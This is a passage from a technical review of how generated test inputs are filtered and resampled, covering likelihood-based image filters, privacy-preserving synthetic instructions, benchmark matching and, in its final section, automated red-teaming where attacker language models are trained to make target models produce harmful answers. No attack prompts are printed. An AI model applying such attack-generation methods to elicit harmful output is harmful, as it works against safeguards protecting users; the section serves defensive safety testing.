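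The researchers repeated the screening with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. It separated digits from clothing as well as the VAE had, with an F-measure of 0.99, and also rejected every test from DeepConcolic. Despite this similar accuracy, PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, including those for the fourth classifier, of which the VAE had rejected under 1%.

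Filtering after the fact also wastes the effort of generating the rejected tests. Dola and colleagues therefore added the score to what DeepXplore tries to maximise:

objective = original objective + λ × reconstruction probability

The weight λ sets how much the score matters. The program changes the image in small steps that raise the objective, and keeps the image once the classifier mislabels it and its score is above the cut-off. From 200 starting images per dataset, this method produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers, with equal or better neuron coverage. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

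The same VAE was used to guide the search and score the results, so these gains show only that the search was good at meeting the VAE's criterion. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) used human judges to test a similar idea, keeping a generator's internal codes closer to their average. Two people judged the generated MNIST digits without knowing how they had been made. The share they accepted as valid examples of the intended digit rose from 44% to 80%, although the 44% is based on only 25 images.

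### Comparison with human judges

Riccio and Tonella had people check the output of automatic filters on a larger scale. They took 1,080 images from five generators. Every image started as the digit 5 or, for the photograph collection ImageNet, as a pizza. In 110 online surveys, 220 paid workers identified what each image showed or said it showed nothing of the right kind. Two workers saw each image, and every survey included an easy question to catch people who weren't paying attention.

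One of the two filters was Dola and colleagues' method, here called DAIV. The other, SelfOracle, came from research on self-driving cars and also uses a VAE, but needs no foreign images. It fits a curve to the reconstruction errors of the training images and uses it to set a threshold that only a chosen percentage of genuine images should exceed, 0.01% in this study.

The 78% agreement between filters and people sounds respectable, but people found most of the images valid. A filter that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, as the study's own counts imply:

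| Agreement with human judges, averaged over generators | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Accepting every image | 96% | 81% | 87% |

The two judges agreed on 914 images and called 95 of them invalid. DAIV rejected 40 of the 95 invalid images, but also 216 of the 819 valid ones. SelfOracle rejected 29 invalid images and 107 valid ones. All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections, and 30 of DAIV's 40, were house numbers that a generator called DeepJanus had redrawn as black-and-white outlines. The filters rejected almost everything DeepJanus made from house numbers, although people could read most of those images.

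On ImageNet, both filters accepted every image. Riccio and Tonella argue that this happened because a VAE trained on so many varied photographs learns edges and textures that it can use to rebuild almost any picture, including one that makes no sense as a whole.

The workers' answers also showed whether images that began as a 5 still showed a 5 after being altered. A generator called Sinvad, which alters the codes inside an image-generating model, often turned the 5 into a different but convincing digit. Both filters accepted all of Sinvad's house-number images, and the workers found 90% of them valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5.

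DAIV's decisions on handwritten digits were particularly unhelpful. It accepted 97% of Sinvad's images, although only 58% of the valid ones had kept their label. It accepted just 35% of DeepXplore's, even though 92% of the valid ones had kept theirs. The filter therefore discarded many real failures because of a greyish background and kept images whose expected label was wrong. A better density model would not fix this, because a convincing 1 is a typical house number even when its expected label is a different digit.

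*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead limits how far a test may move from its starting image. The method relies on the observation that, in real image collections, pictures with different labels lie at least some distance 2r apart, so an image generated within r of a 5 should still be a 5. The resulting tests are less novel, since the generator can only explore the neighbourhood of images the tester already has.

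### The choice of foreign images

DAIV's cut-off depends heavily on the foreign set. Suppose genuine digits score between 60 and 100 and pictures of clothing score between 0 and 20. Every cut-off from just above 20 up to 60 separates them perfectly, so cut-offs of 30 and 50 have the same F-measure. But a readable digit on a grey background might score 40, which would pass at 30 and fail at 50. If the tester chose foreign images that scored up to 70, the best cut-off would probably rise and reject some genuine digits.

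SelfOracle accepted 99% of the house-number images generated by DeepXplore, while DAIV accepted only 51%. Riccio and Tonella attribute the difference mainly to how the two VAEs were trained, but DAIV had also placed the rejected images closer to CIFAR-10, its foreign set. DAIV rejected 59 handwritten digits generated by DLFuzz that people could read, while SelfOracle rejected none.

For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella followed the advice to pick foreign images of the same size from different categories, and chose celebrity faces. The VAE could also rebuild many of the faces, so their scores overlapped with those of the ImageNet images and no cut-off separated the two well. Riccio and Tonella suggest using foreign images that also differ in low-level features such as texture. That would make a cut-off easier to find, but a tester mostly needs to separate readable digits from damaged ones, and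 very different images give little information about that boundary.

### Foreign images with high likelihood

A cut-off doesn't help if foreign images score higher than genuine ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this problem in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photos of house numbers. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower number means a more probable image. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit is a factor of two in likelihood.

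A Glow model trained on clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, at 1.83 bits against 2.96. The same effect appeared in VAEs and in PixelCNN, the predecessor of PixelCNN++. However, the effect did not hold in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Dola and colleagues knew of this problem and chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on them do not have it, so their good F-measures come from the easier case. If a tester has a clothing classifier and uses digits as the foreign set, a filter that rejects low-likelihood images would tend to accept the digits.

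Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed as an explanation that a very plain image can have a higher likelihood than any real photograph while being nothing like a typical one. A biased coin illustrates this. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur because almost every sequence has around 600 heads. Their test checks whether an image's likelihood is close to the values that genuine images receive, so it can flag images for being too probable. It detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, though a foreign image can still pass if its likelihood is ordinary.

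*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) offers a related explanation of why models can give a high likelihood to simple images from outside the training data but not generate such images. Likelihood is a density, and a region can be very dense but so thin that it holds almost no probability. The paper adds a second threshold on an estimate of how many directions an image can vary in locally, which is low for images in such thin regions.

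Better models may not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020) that density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose the brightness x of some images is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has density 1. If someone records y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y). An image with x = 0.1 now has density 5 and one with x = 0.9 has density 0.56, although the images are the same. A tester who relies on density therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that the chosen format is the right one.

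The most recent broad study, *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026), ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the density that several models gave them. Simpler images generally ranked higher. PixelCNN++'s ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking from smallest to largest JPEG file size. The image-generating model iGPT kept almost the same ranking even after being trained on a single complex image, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 at two stages of training. DINOv2 was an exception, which the researchers attributed to the images' low resolution.

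This bias could explain why PixelCNN++ rejected every handwritten digit from DLFuzz. DLFuzz adds noise, which is hard to compress. In Riccio and Tonella's separate batch of DLFuzz digits, the two judges agreed on 99, and people could read all of them.

Researchers have proposed many corrections, such as subtracting a measure of complexity from the score. Lu and colleagues tried a version of this, but the corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, distorts each image before scoring it, applying more distortion to images that are less similar to a stored set of genuine images. This restored the expected order on standard benchmarks. But it also worked when the model received only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the comparison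 with the stored images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes the earlier corrections for still reducing a model's output to one or a few numbers. It instead uses the likelihoods from every part of the model and evaluates whole batches.

### Several measures and some human labels

A tester can have people label some of the generated tests instead of depending on one score and an arbitrary foreign set. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, did this with a company that detects faults in power equipment. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know whether its system would work in Canadian weather, so it used an image model to add rain, fog and snow. Some of the resulting images were useless, including one in which the snow hid the equipment completely.

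Their tool, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures. These include differences between pixels, similarity of embeddings, and a VAE's reconstruction error. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of values indicate a valid image, and then works through the rest:

1. It labels every remaining image for which its confidence is above a chosen level.
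2. A person labels a random handful of the images that are left.
3. The classifier trains again on all the labels so far, and the process repeats until no images remain.

The researchers tested it on 6,493 altered power-grid images and 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images. At equal labelling effort, average accuracy was 97%. Without the repeated questions to people, combining the measures raised accuracy by 4.6% over a filter based on visual information fidelity (how much of the original image's visual information survives) and by 15% over one based on a VAE. The repeated questions added another 7.5%. If these figures are right, the paper's headline gain of at least 12.9% is slightly too high, because it appears to add the 7.5% to a 5.4% gain in precision.

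The tool needs a lot of human labelling to reach high accuracy. On the power-grid images, people had to label 19.5% of the set to reach 96% accuracy and 43% to reach 99%. On CIFAR-10, they had to label 48.8% and 82.1% to reach the same levels. These accuracies count every human label as correct, so at 99% on CIFAR-10 all the errors are among the 17.9% of images that the tool labelled, and about one in 18 of those was wrong.

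The VAE's reconstruction error barely correlated with human judgements of validity (0.02 on the power-grid images and −0.09 on CIFAR-10). The correlation for cosine similarity between embeddings reached 0.78 on the power-grid images but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, where no single measure exceeded 0.28 in absolute value. Ghobari and colleagues think the VAE did badly on the power-grid images because they had not adapted its design to that dataset. This is plausible, but many testers would not have the time or expertise to adapt it.

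Unlike DAIV, which checks whether a test image looks typical, HiL-TV checks whether an alteration preserved what the original showed. Experts at the company confirmed, for example, that a cracked insulator was still cracked under the added snow. This guards against wrong labels, but it requires an original to compare with each test.

### Failures on invalid images

All these filters rest on the view that a classifier is not at fault when it fails on an invalid image. Similarly, if a square-root function is not specified for negative numbers, a tester who reports its failure on one as a bug has misread the specification. When an image shows no digit, any digit the classifier outputs is wrong, and a developer who investigates the error is wasting time.

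Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a classifier's error in a way that makes the argument more precise:

error = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x)

N(x) is the classifier's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An image that never occurs in use adds nothing to the error, even if the classifier gets it wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that searching for failures on very rare inputs wastes the testing budget.

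The counterargument is that a deployed classifier rarely has a check that blocks invalid images. Riccio and Tonella note that a square-root function can return an error message, but an animal classifier given a picture of a car will name an animal. A system that relies on the classifier may then act on that answer. Riccio and Tonella also concede that a faulty camera, with no attacker involved, could produce corruptions like those of the pixel-altering generators. Bensalem and colleagues add that learning systems often work in open, changing surroundings, where O(x) is hard to know in advance. A filter that uses the training data in place of O(x) treats anything the developers failed to collect as something that doesn't occur in use.

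The disagreement is partly about whether the test is of the classifier alone or the whole system. If f(x) can include "refuse to answer", a confident answer to a meaningless image is an error of the whole system, even if the classifier was never designed to refuse. The argument for discarding invalid images is strong when a developer wants to know how well the classifier reads digits, or wants a coverage figure that meaningless images can't inflate, but it is much weaker when someone has to decide whether the system is safe to deploy.

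Dola and colleagues suggest putting a detector in front of the classifier to reject images unlike the training data. Testers would then check the classifier only on images that the detector should accept, and check the detector on a wider range, including the tests that a filter discards. But testers should not use the same VAE as both filter and detector. If the VAE rejects readable digits on a grey background, the deployed system will reject them too, and the filter will already have removed the tests that could have revealed the problem.

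## Synthetic instructions resampled to match those of real users

The image filters discard individual bad tests. When every test is acceptable but the generator produces too many of some kinds, a filter can discard tests of those kinds until the proportions match the reference sample.

### Discarding and weighting

The textbook method is rejection sampling. Let p(x) be how often an input x occurs among real inputs, and q(x) how often the generator produces it. The filter keeps each candidate with probability

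p(x) / (M q(x))

M is at least as large as the highest value of p/q, so the probability of keeping x, p(x) / (M q(x)), never exceeds 1. An input x then enters the kept set at the rate q(x) × p(x) / (M q(x)) = p(x)/M. Because q(x) cancels, the kept inputs follow the same distribution as real users' inputs. On average, one candidate in M is kept.

Suppose the bank has its generator write 2,000 new messages, and sorts them and its 1,000 real ones into three groups:

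| | Card delivery | Unfamiliar charges | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Candidates | 1,400 | 400 | 200 |
| Ratio p/q | 0.57 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chance of keeping a candidate | 19% | 50% | 100% |
| Expected number kept | 267 | 200 | 200 |

The highest ratio is 3, so M is 3 and the filter keeps about 667 messages, in the same proportions as the real messages. It discards the other 1,333 or so, which may have nothing wrong with them.

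The bank could instead run all 2,000 tests and give each result an importance weight, w = p/q:

failure rate = Σ wᵢ eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

eᵢ is 1 if the chatbot fails test i and 0 if it passes. If the chatbot fails 5% of the card questions, 10% of the questions about charges and 30% of the rest, the unweighted failure rate is 8.5% and the weighted rate is 14%. Customers would experience the weighted rate, provided that the generated messages in each group are as hard as the real ones.

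The weighted result is roughly as precise as one from 1,267 tests in the right proportions, by the common rule of thumb (Σw)² / Σw², compared with 667 after rejection sampling. Weighting is the better choice if tests are easy to run, but the bank may prefer the smaller set if a person has to read every answer.

Neither method can supply a kind of message that the generator never writes. If the third group had only 2 candidates instead of 200, each would have a weight of 300, and those two tests would determine 30% of the result. With no candidates, q is zero, the ratio is infinite and no M exists. The message from a customer who reports a stolen card half in Spanish then has to come from a different generator or from a person.

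Another difficulty is that nobody knows p or q for text. The bank could train a density model on each set and take the ratio p/q, which, unlike a density, doesn't depend on how the data are recorded. But estimating two densities well is a lot of work, so it is simpler to sort the items into groups and count them, as in the table.

### One million candidates in 1,000 groups

*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter for training data. Companies train chatbots on instructions that users typed, and annotators read those instructions to write or judge answers. The researchers used a language model to check 12,472 instructions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and it flagged possibly sensitive text in more than 20% of them. People checked samples of the flagged text and found that 21%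 to 41% was actually sensitive, depending on the category. Privacy can also keep testers from seeing real inputs, such as messages from a bank's customers.

The generator was LLaMA 13B, an open language model, which the researchers trained on 180,000 real instructions under differential privacy. This is a guarantee about any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one instruction:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

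A is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results. When ε and δ are small, including or leaving out one person's instruction barely changes the probability of any training result. Training achieves this by adding random noise, which also made the generated instructions less like real ones.

The researchers generated one million instructions and then resampled them:

1. The program embeds every real and synthetic instruction with a model called Sentence-T5.
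2. A clustering program sorts the synthetic instructions into K = 1,000 groups of similar ones and finds the centre of each group.
3. Each real instruction counts as one vote for the group with the nearest centre.
4. The program adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 10 to each group's count, so that the counts do not reveal whether any one person's instruction was included.
5. It divides each noisy count by the number of real instructions to get the group's share, p.
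6. To build a set of T instructions, it draws T × p of them at random from each group, rounded up. It draws none if the noisy count is negative, and stops if a group has too few.

Suppose the noise changes the real counts for the bank's three groups from 400, 300 and 300 to 407, 288 and 304. For a set of 500, the program draws 204, 144 and 152 messages. For a set of 700, the program would need 213 messages from the third group, which has only 200 candidates, so it stops. The largest set it could build from these 2,000 candidates is 657.

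The same limit applied to the million synthetic instructions. At ε ≈ 6, the filter kept about 310,000 of them. If it could not have kept more, the most underrepresented group's share of the real instructions was about 3.2 times its share of the synthetic ones. Selecting the 180,000 instructions used in the main experiments required about 574,000 candidates at ε ≈ 6 and about 743,000 at ε ≈ 3, where the privacy guarantee is stronger and the generator is worse.

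The noise matters little for common kinds of instruction. The average group received 180 votes, so a typical error of 10 is about 6%. But if a group has only 10 real votes, its count could easily double or fall to zero. A group with no real votes will receive about four instructions on average, because the program sets negative counts to zero but keeps positive ones. Even 500 such groups would add only about 2,000 instructions to the 180,000.

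Yu and colleagues found that the group with the most votes contained questions about programming in Python, while the groups with the fewest had no coherent meaning. The filter therefore also removes some nonsense, but only when the nonsense forms its own groups. It samples at random within each group, so a garbled question grouped with the Python questions is as likely to be kept as a good one.

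The voting can also hide gaps in the generator's output. The groups come from the synthetic instructions alone, and every real instruction votes for the nearest centre, however far away. Suppose 50 real customers report stolen cards and the generator has produced no such reports. Their votes would probably go to card delivery, and the filter would keep more delivery questions. In rejection sampling, however, the infinite ratio would reveal the gap. A tester can look for such cases by listing the real messages furthest from their nearest centre.

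### MAUVE with and without the filter

To measure the remaining difference, Yu and colleagues used MAUVE, a score that Pillutla and colleagues introduced in *MAUVE* (2021). It also begins by sorting embeddings into groups, 500 in this case. Let P be the real set's shares of the groups and Q the synthetic set's. The calculation relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖R) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Rⱼ)

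which is large when P has many items in groups where R has few. It is infinite if R has none, so MAUVE compares P and Q with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. KL(Q‖R) is high if the generator writes things that real users rarely write, which is a lack of fidelity. KL(P‖R) is high if it misses things they do write, which is a lack of diversity. The formula exp(−c × KL), with a constant c, turns each divergence into a number between 0 and 1. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the two numbers trace a curve, and the area under it is the MAUVE score. Two identical sets score 1.

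With λ = ½ and c = 5, the bank's unfiltered messages have a fidelity of 0.76 and a diversity of 0.78, which give one point on the curve.

The researchers computed MAUVE once from the embeddings and once from how often each single word or word piece occurs. For comparison, they also scored FLAN, a public collection of instructions adapted from standard language-processing datasets:

| MAUVE against real instructions | Single words | Embeddings |
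|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| ε ≈ 3, unfiltered | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| ε ≈ 3, filtered | 0.958 | 0.967 |
| ε ≈ 6, unfiltered | 0.942 | 0.912 |
| ε ≈ 6, filtered | 0.961 | 0.975 |
| No privacy, unfiltered | 0.983 | 0.991 |
| No privacy, filtered | 0.989 | 0.999 |

The filter helps, but the embedding scores overstate how much, because the filter balances groups in the same Sentence-T5 embedding used to compute those scores. Word frequencies are a more independent check. With the two private generators, the filter closed about 70% of the gap to a perfect score when measured by embedding, but only 33% to 38% when measured by word frequency.

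Filtering helped weaker generators more. With a much smaller model, GPT2-Large, it raised the embedding score from 0.647 to 0.825 for film reviews and from 0.594 to 0.811 for medical abstracts. The researchers generated 750,000 texts for each and kept about a tenth.

They also trained chatbots on the synthetic instructions, with answers written by a second model. GPT-4 compared each chatbot's replies to 800 unseen real instructions with those of a chatbot trained on FLAN. At ε ≈ 6, the smaller chatbot won 62.7% of comparisons after training on unfiltered instructions and 67.8% after training on filtered ones. With real instructions and no privacy protection, it won 68.9%. Filtered instructions at ε ≈ 3 gave 65.6%, which is higher than unfiltered instructions at ε ≈ 6 despite the stronger privacy protection. Filtering itself weakened privacy only slightly, raising ε from 5.94 to 5.98.

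### Fewer candidates and finer groups

A smaller pool of candidates can give a worse match. When Yu and colleagues started from 500,000 candidates instead of a million, some groups ran out of candidates at K = 1,000 and K = 2,000, and the program had to draw the same instructions more than once. The MAUVE scores were lower for large K. In a test set, running an identical test twice mostly doubles its weight, so repeated draws are a less convenient form of importance weighting.

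Fewer groups require fewer candidates but make the match coarser. With K = 100, for example, all programming questions might fall into a few groups, and the filter would not match the mix of languages within each. As K increased from 100 to 2,000, the scores rose and then levelled off or fell. At K = 2,000 the average group has only 90 votes, and noise with a standard deviation of 30, the higher of the two levels tested, would change such a count by about a third. A tester who adds no privacy noise can use more groups, but small groups are also subject to sampling error. If a group contains only four of the bank's 1,000 real messages, its true share could easily be half or double its share of the sample.

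Yu and colleagues also filtered the reference sample heavily. They began with a million conversations and kept only the first message of each English one, which left about 780,000. They then dropped conversations that contained redacted names or that a moderation tool had flagged as inappropriate, leaving 500,000. Finally, they removed repeated and overlapping instructions, along with more than 16,000 that followed two templates about the chemical industry, and ended with about 200,000.

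These choices are reasonable for training data, but they mean that a question asked a thousand times counts once and many attacks are missing. The resampled instructions therefore match a collection of varied, acceptable requests. A tester who wants the deployment distribution would need to count repeats and keep the attacks, at least when calculating the shares.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence in RealClawBench

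Filtering can also distort a set that began as real data. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, built a benchmark from people's sessions with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. From 76,155 sessions that involved such tools, they removed automatic messages, unclear requests and tasks whose outcome a program could not check. They then rewrote each remaining request to make sense on its own and rebuilt the files it needed. This left 281 tasks, about one for every 271 sessions.

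They sampled tasks before the final quality checks, so that those checks could not decide what the target mix was, and guaranteed rare categories a minimum number of places. They then compared the final set with the original sessions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R), with R = ½P + ½Q

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two divergences that MAUVE uses at λ = ½. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when two sets share no category. For the bank's three groups, it was 0.075 bits before filtering and would be about 0.0001 bits after the draw of 204, 144 and 152.

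The final tasks differed from the original sessions by 0.029 bits in task type, 0.023 in number of user messages, 0.045 in number of tools available and 0.023 in number of tool calls. Because all four values are below 0.05, Lv and colleagues conclude that the filtering preserved the distribution of real use.

That conclusion is too generous, because 0.05 bits is not a very small difference. If fixing code made up half of all sessions but only a quarter of the benchmark, the divergence would be 0.049 bits. Comparing real sessions with each other would also have provided a useful baseline. With five types of task, a random draw of 281 sessions would differ from the full set by only about 0.003 bits on average, so the benchmark's actual divergence is about eleven times what chance would produce. Some of this presumably comes from the places reserved for rare categories, which a tester may well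 want.

The result also depends on the categories used. When Lv and colleagues compared RealClawBench with other benchmarks, they classified tasks differently, and the same 281 tasks were 0.146 bits from the same sessions. The other benchmarks were further away, from 0.283 bits for WildClawBench, which also uses OpenClaw, to 1 bit for WebArena, which tests work on websites. The order at the top stayed the same when they used 11,638 later sessions that had contributed no tasks. RealClawBench was 0.120 bits from those sessions, which is good evidence that it is closer to this kind of use than the other benchmarks are, even if one doubts the 0.05 figure.

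Each of the four figures measures one property, so a set could match real sessions on all four and still combine the properties wrongly. Suppose half of real sessions fix code and take many messages, and the other half look up facts and take one message. A benchmark split evenly between one-message code fixes and many-message fact searches would have a divergence of 0 on both properties. The figures also don't measure what the conversion removed, which is more likely to include tasks that depend on private services or require judgements of taste. Every session came from employees of one organisation.

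Lv and colleagues also define a weighted score, which multiplies a model's pass rate in each category by that category's share of real sessions:

S = Σ_c p(c) × (pass rate in category c)

This importance weighting by category corrects for the extra tasks in rare categories. The weights matter more when the model's performance varies more between categories. When the researchers gave 31 kinds of task equal weight instead of counting every task equally, none of the 14 models' scores moved by more than 2.9 percentage points. The score of the bank's chatbot would change much more, because it fails six times as often on one group as on another.

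### Does a closer match make a dataset more useful?

*SynQuE* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) tests whether a few unlabeled real inputs are enough to tell which of several synthetic datasets will train the best model. Chen and Zhong trained a model on each dataset, ranked the datasets by how well the models performed on real data, and compared that ranking with those from several measures. MMD and MAUVE compare the synthetic and real inputs directly. Proxy-A-distance (PAD) measures how easily a classifier can tell them apart. In LENS, their own method, one language model lists how the two sets differ and another uses the list to judge single items. Mean distance to medoid (MDM) measures only the spread of the synthetic data, without using the real inputs.

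The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For every measure, a positive value means it favoured the better datasets. The values for database queries and images are averages over three databases and three groups of images, respectively.

| Task | MMD | MAUVE | PAD | LENS | MDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
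| Mood of financial tweets | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Writing database queries | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Classifying images | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.30 |
| Navigating websites | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.11 |

The measures were moderately informative for tweets and database queries. On database queries, the three datasets with the best MAUVE scores gave an average accuracy of 43.8%, compared with 37.8% for all the datasets. On one database, the averages were 38.4% and 30.4%.

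The measures were mostly close to useless on images and websites. MMD did best on images, but its correlation was 0.66 for one group of images and 0.09 for another. For websites, no measure raised the average score by more than 0.7 points, from 25.8% to 26.5%. Chen and Zhong recommend LENS for such long tasks because a single embedding loses too much detail, but a correlation of 0.15 is weak support. They also describe LENS as the only measure with a positive correlation throughout, although their figures include −0.28 for one group of images.

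MDM predicted performance on tweets better than any measure that used the real inputs, and came second on database queries. In these two tasks, variety alone predicted performance about as well as similarity did, which casts some doubt on the idea that a dataset is useful because it is close to real data. The researchers suggest using MDM to guard against mode collapse, but on images it ranked worse datasets higher. Its top three datasets averaged 54.7%, compared with 56.9% for all the datasets.

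The correlations also depended heavily on the number of real inputs. On database queries, MAUVE's average correlation was 0.23 with 25 real questions, 0.55 with 30 and 0.67 with 50. PAD's rose from 0.16 with 25 to 0.59 with 50. MAUVE's large jump between 25 and 30 suggests that chance plays a big part when there are only a few dozen real inputs, so small differences in these scores aren't reliable at that size.

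All of these results concern training data, and a good training set is not necessarily a good test. A thousand ordinary questions may teach a model a great deal, but as a test they are uninformative if every system answers them correctly. A direct check would take several generated test sets at different distances from real inputs and see whether the closer sets produce rankings of systems more like those from real inputs. Nubank's comparison was similar but used only two simulators.

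## Red-team generators that repeat a few kinds of attack

Resampling can correct a generator's proportions only if the generator produces every kind of input at least occasionally. Generators used in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness, often don't. Many testers now train a second language model to write the prompts, and it tends to find a few that work and repeat them with small changes. Beutel and colleagues described the trade-off between the effectiveness and variety of attacks in 2024.

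### Why the generator repeats itself

During training, an attacker model writes a prompt, a target model answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. That probability is the attacker's reward, so training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that received high rewards.

Suppose prompt A succeeds 90% of the time and prompt B, which exposes a different weakness, succeeds 80% of the time. If the attacker writes A with probability p and B otherwise, its average reward is 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 0.1p. This is highest when p is 1, so the best strategy is never to write B. In practice the attacker may never discover B, because it learns only from prompts it has written, and once A works it writes less of everything else.

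Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the attacker's original way of writing. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the best strategy under this penalty:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here p₀(x) is the probability that the original model would write prompt x, r(x) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model writes A and B equally often, A becomes 2.7 times as common as B when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as common when β is 0.01. A large β preserves variety, but it also keeps the attacker's prompts close to what the original model would write.

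In the simplest version of a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, the attacker instead learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so A and B would make up 53% and 47% of the output. In practice, Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNets still concentrate on whatever is easiest to discover. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to the training method, which has to estimate the total reward of all possible prompts and often gets it badly wrong.

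### 939 successes and three attacks

An item-level filter doesn't catch this repetition. It passed all 200 of the bank's card-delivery questions, and if the bank has 40 recorded attempts to misuse its chatbot, ten of each of four kinds, the filter would also pass 200 variations on one of those attempts.

The success rate doesn't show the problem either. Kwon and colleagues trained an attacker with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, against a small open language model. About 939 of its 1,024 prompts (91.7%) succeeded. When the researchers grouped successful prompts whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.7, they found only three groups on average, so a developer who read all 939 would have discovered at most about three weaknesses.

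They compared several other attackers, including their own, Stable-GFlowNet. The table shows four of them:

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct attacks | Dense clusters | Average distance | Hazard categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model shown examples | 2.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 8 | 0.80 | 7 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 18 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 81 | 0.48 | 7 |

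"Distinct attacks" are the groups just described. "Dense clusters" are places where several successful prompts lie close together, so isolated prompts don't count. "Average distance" is the mean cosine distance between pairs of prompt embeddings.

The most varied attacker depends on the measure. Jailbreak-R1, a larger model that the researchers used as published instead of training it on this target, has the highest average distance and more than four times as many distinct attacks as the earlier GFlowNet. But it has fewer than half as many dense clusters, because its few successes were almost all different from one another. Stable-GFlowNet found the most distinct attacks, although only about one success in seven was new. Jailbreak-R1's output is easier to use if people have to read every successful prompt, but Stable-GFlowNet is more useful if prompts are easy to generate and a program can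 group them.

Average distance is the least reliable of these measures, because a batch with two kinds of prompt can get a better score than a batch with ten. If 200 prompts are split evenly between two kinds that lie a distance of 1 apart, half of all pairs are mixed and the average distance is about 0.5. If 200 prompts are spread evenly over ten kinds, with any two kinds 0.5 apart, nine pairs in ten are mixed but the average is only about 0.45.

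Yun and colleagues ran into this problem when attackers with a high average distance turned out to keep to a few categories of harm. They therefore had a safety classifier assign each prompt to one of 11 hazard categories, and counted the distance between two prompts as 0 if they shared a category and 1 if they didn't. The average over pairs is approximately

1 − Σ_c p(c)²

where p(c) is the share of prompts in category c. A batch spread evenly over six categories scores 0.83. A batch with 95% of its prompts in one category and 1% in each of five others scores 0.10, although it also covers six. Simply counting categories would miss that difference.

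### Retraining the target between rounds

Yun and colleagues tried to prevent repetition by changing the target. After each round of attacks, they trained the target to refuse the prompts found so far, then restarted the attacker from its original state. Prompts that had worked no longer earned a reward, so the attacker had to find others. Variety increased over about five rounds and then levelled off. Retraining the target took 78 minutes, in addition to the 22.5 hours spent training the attacker.

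The paper reports that the method found prompts in 6 of the 11 hazard categories, while three earlier methods, including one with an explicit reward for novelty, each found prompts in only one. The evidence for this is a table with one example prompt for each of the six categories, so it doesn't show how evenly the method's output was spread across them.

At least one of the six also looks like a false alarm. It is an ordinary question about treating an illness, and the classifier counted the target's standard medical advice as harmful. A tester who rewards category coverage may collect many such prompts, because a category in which the classifier makes mistakes is easy to fill.

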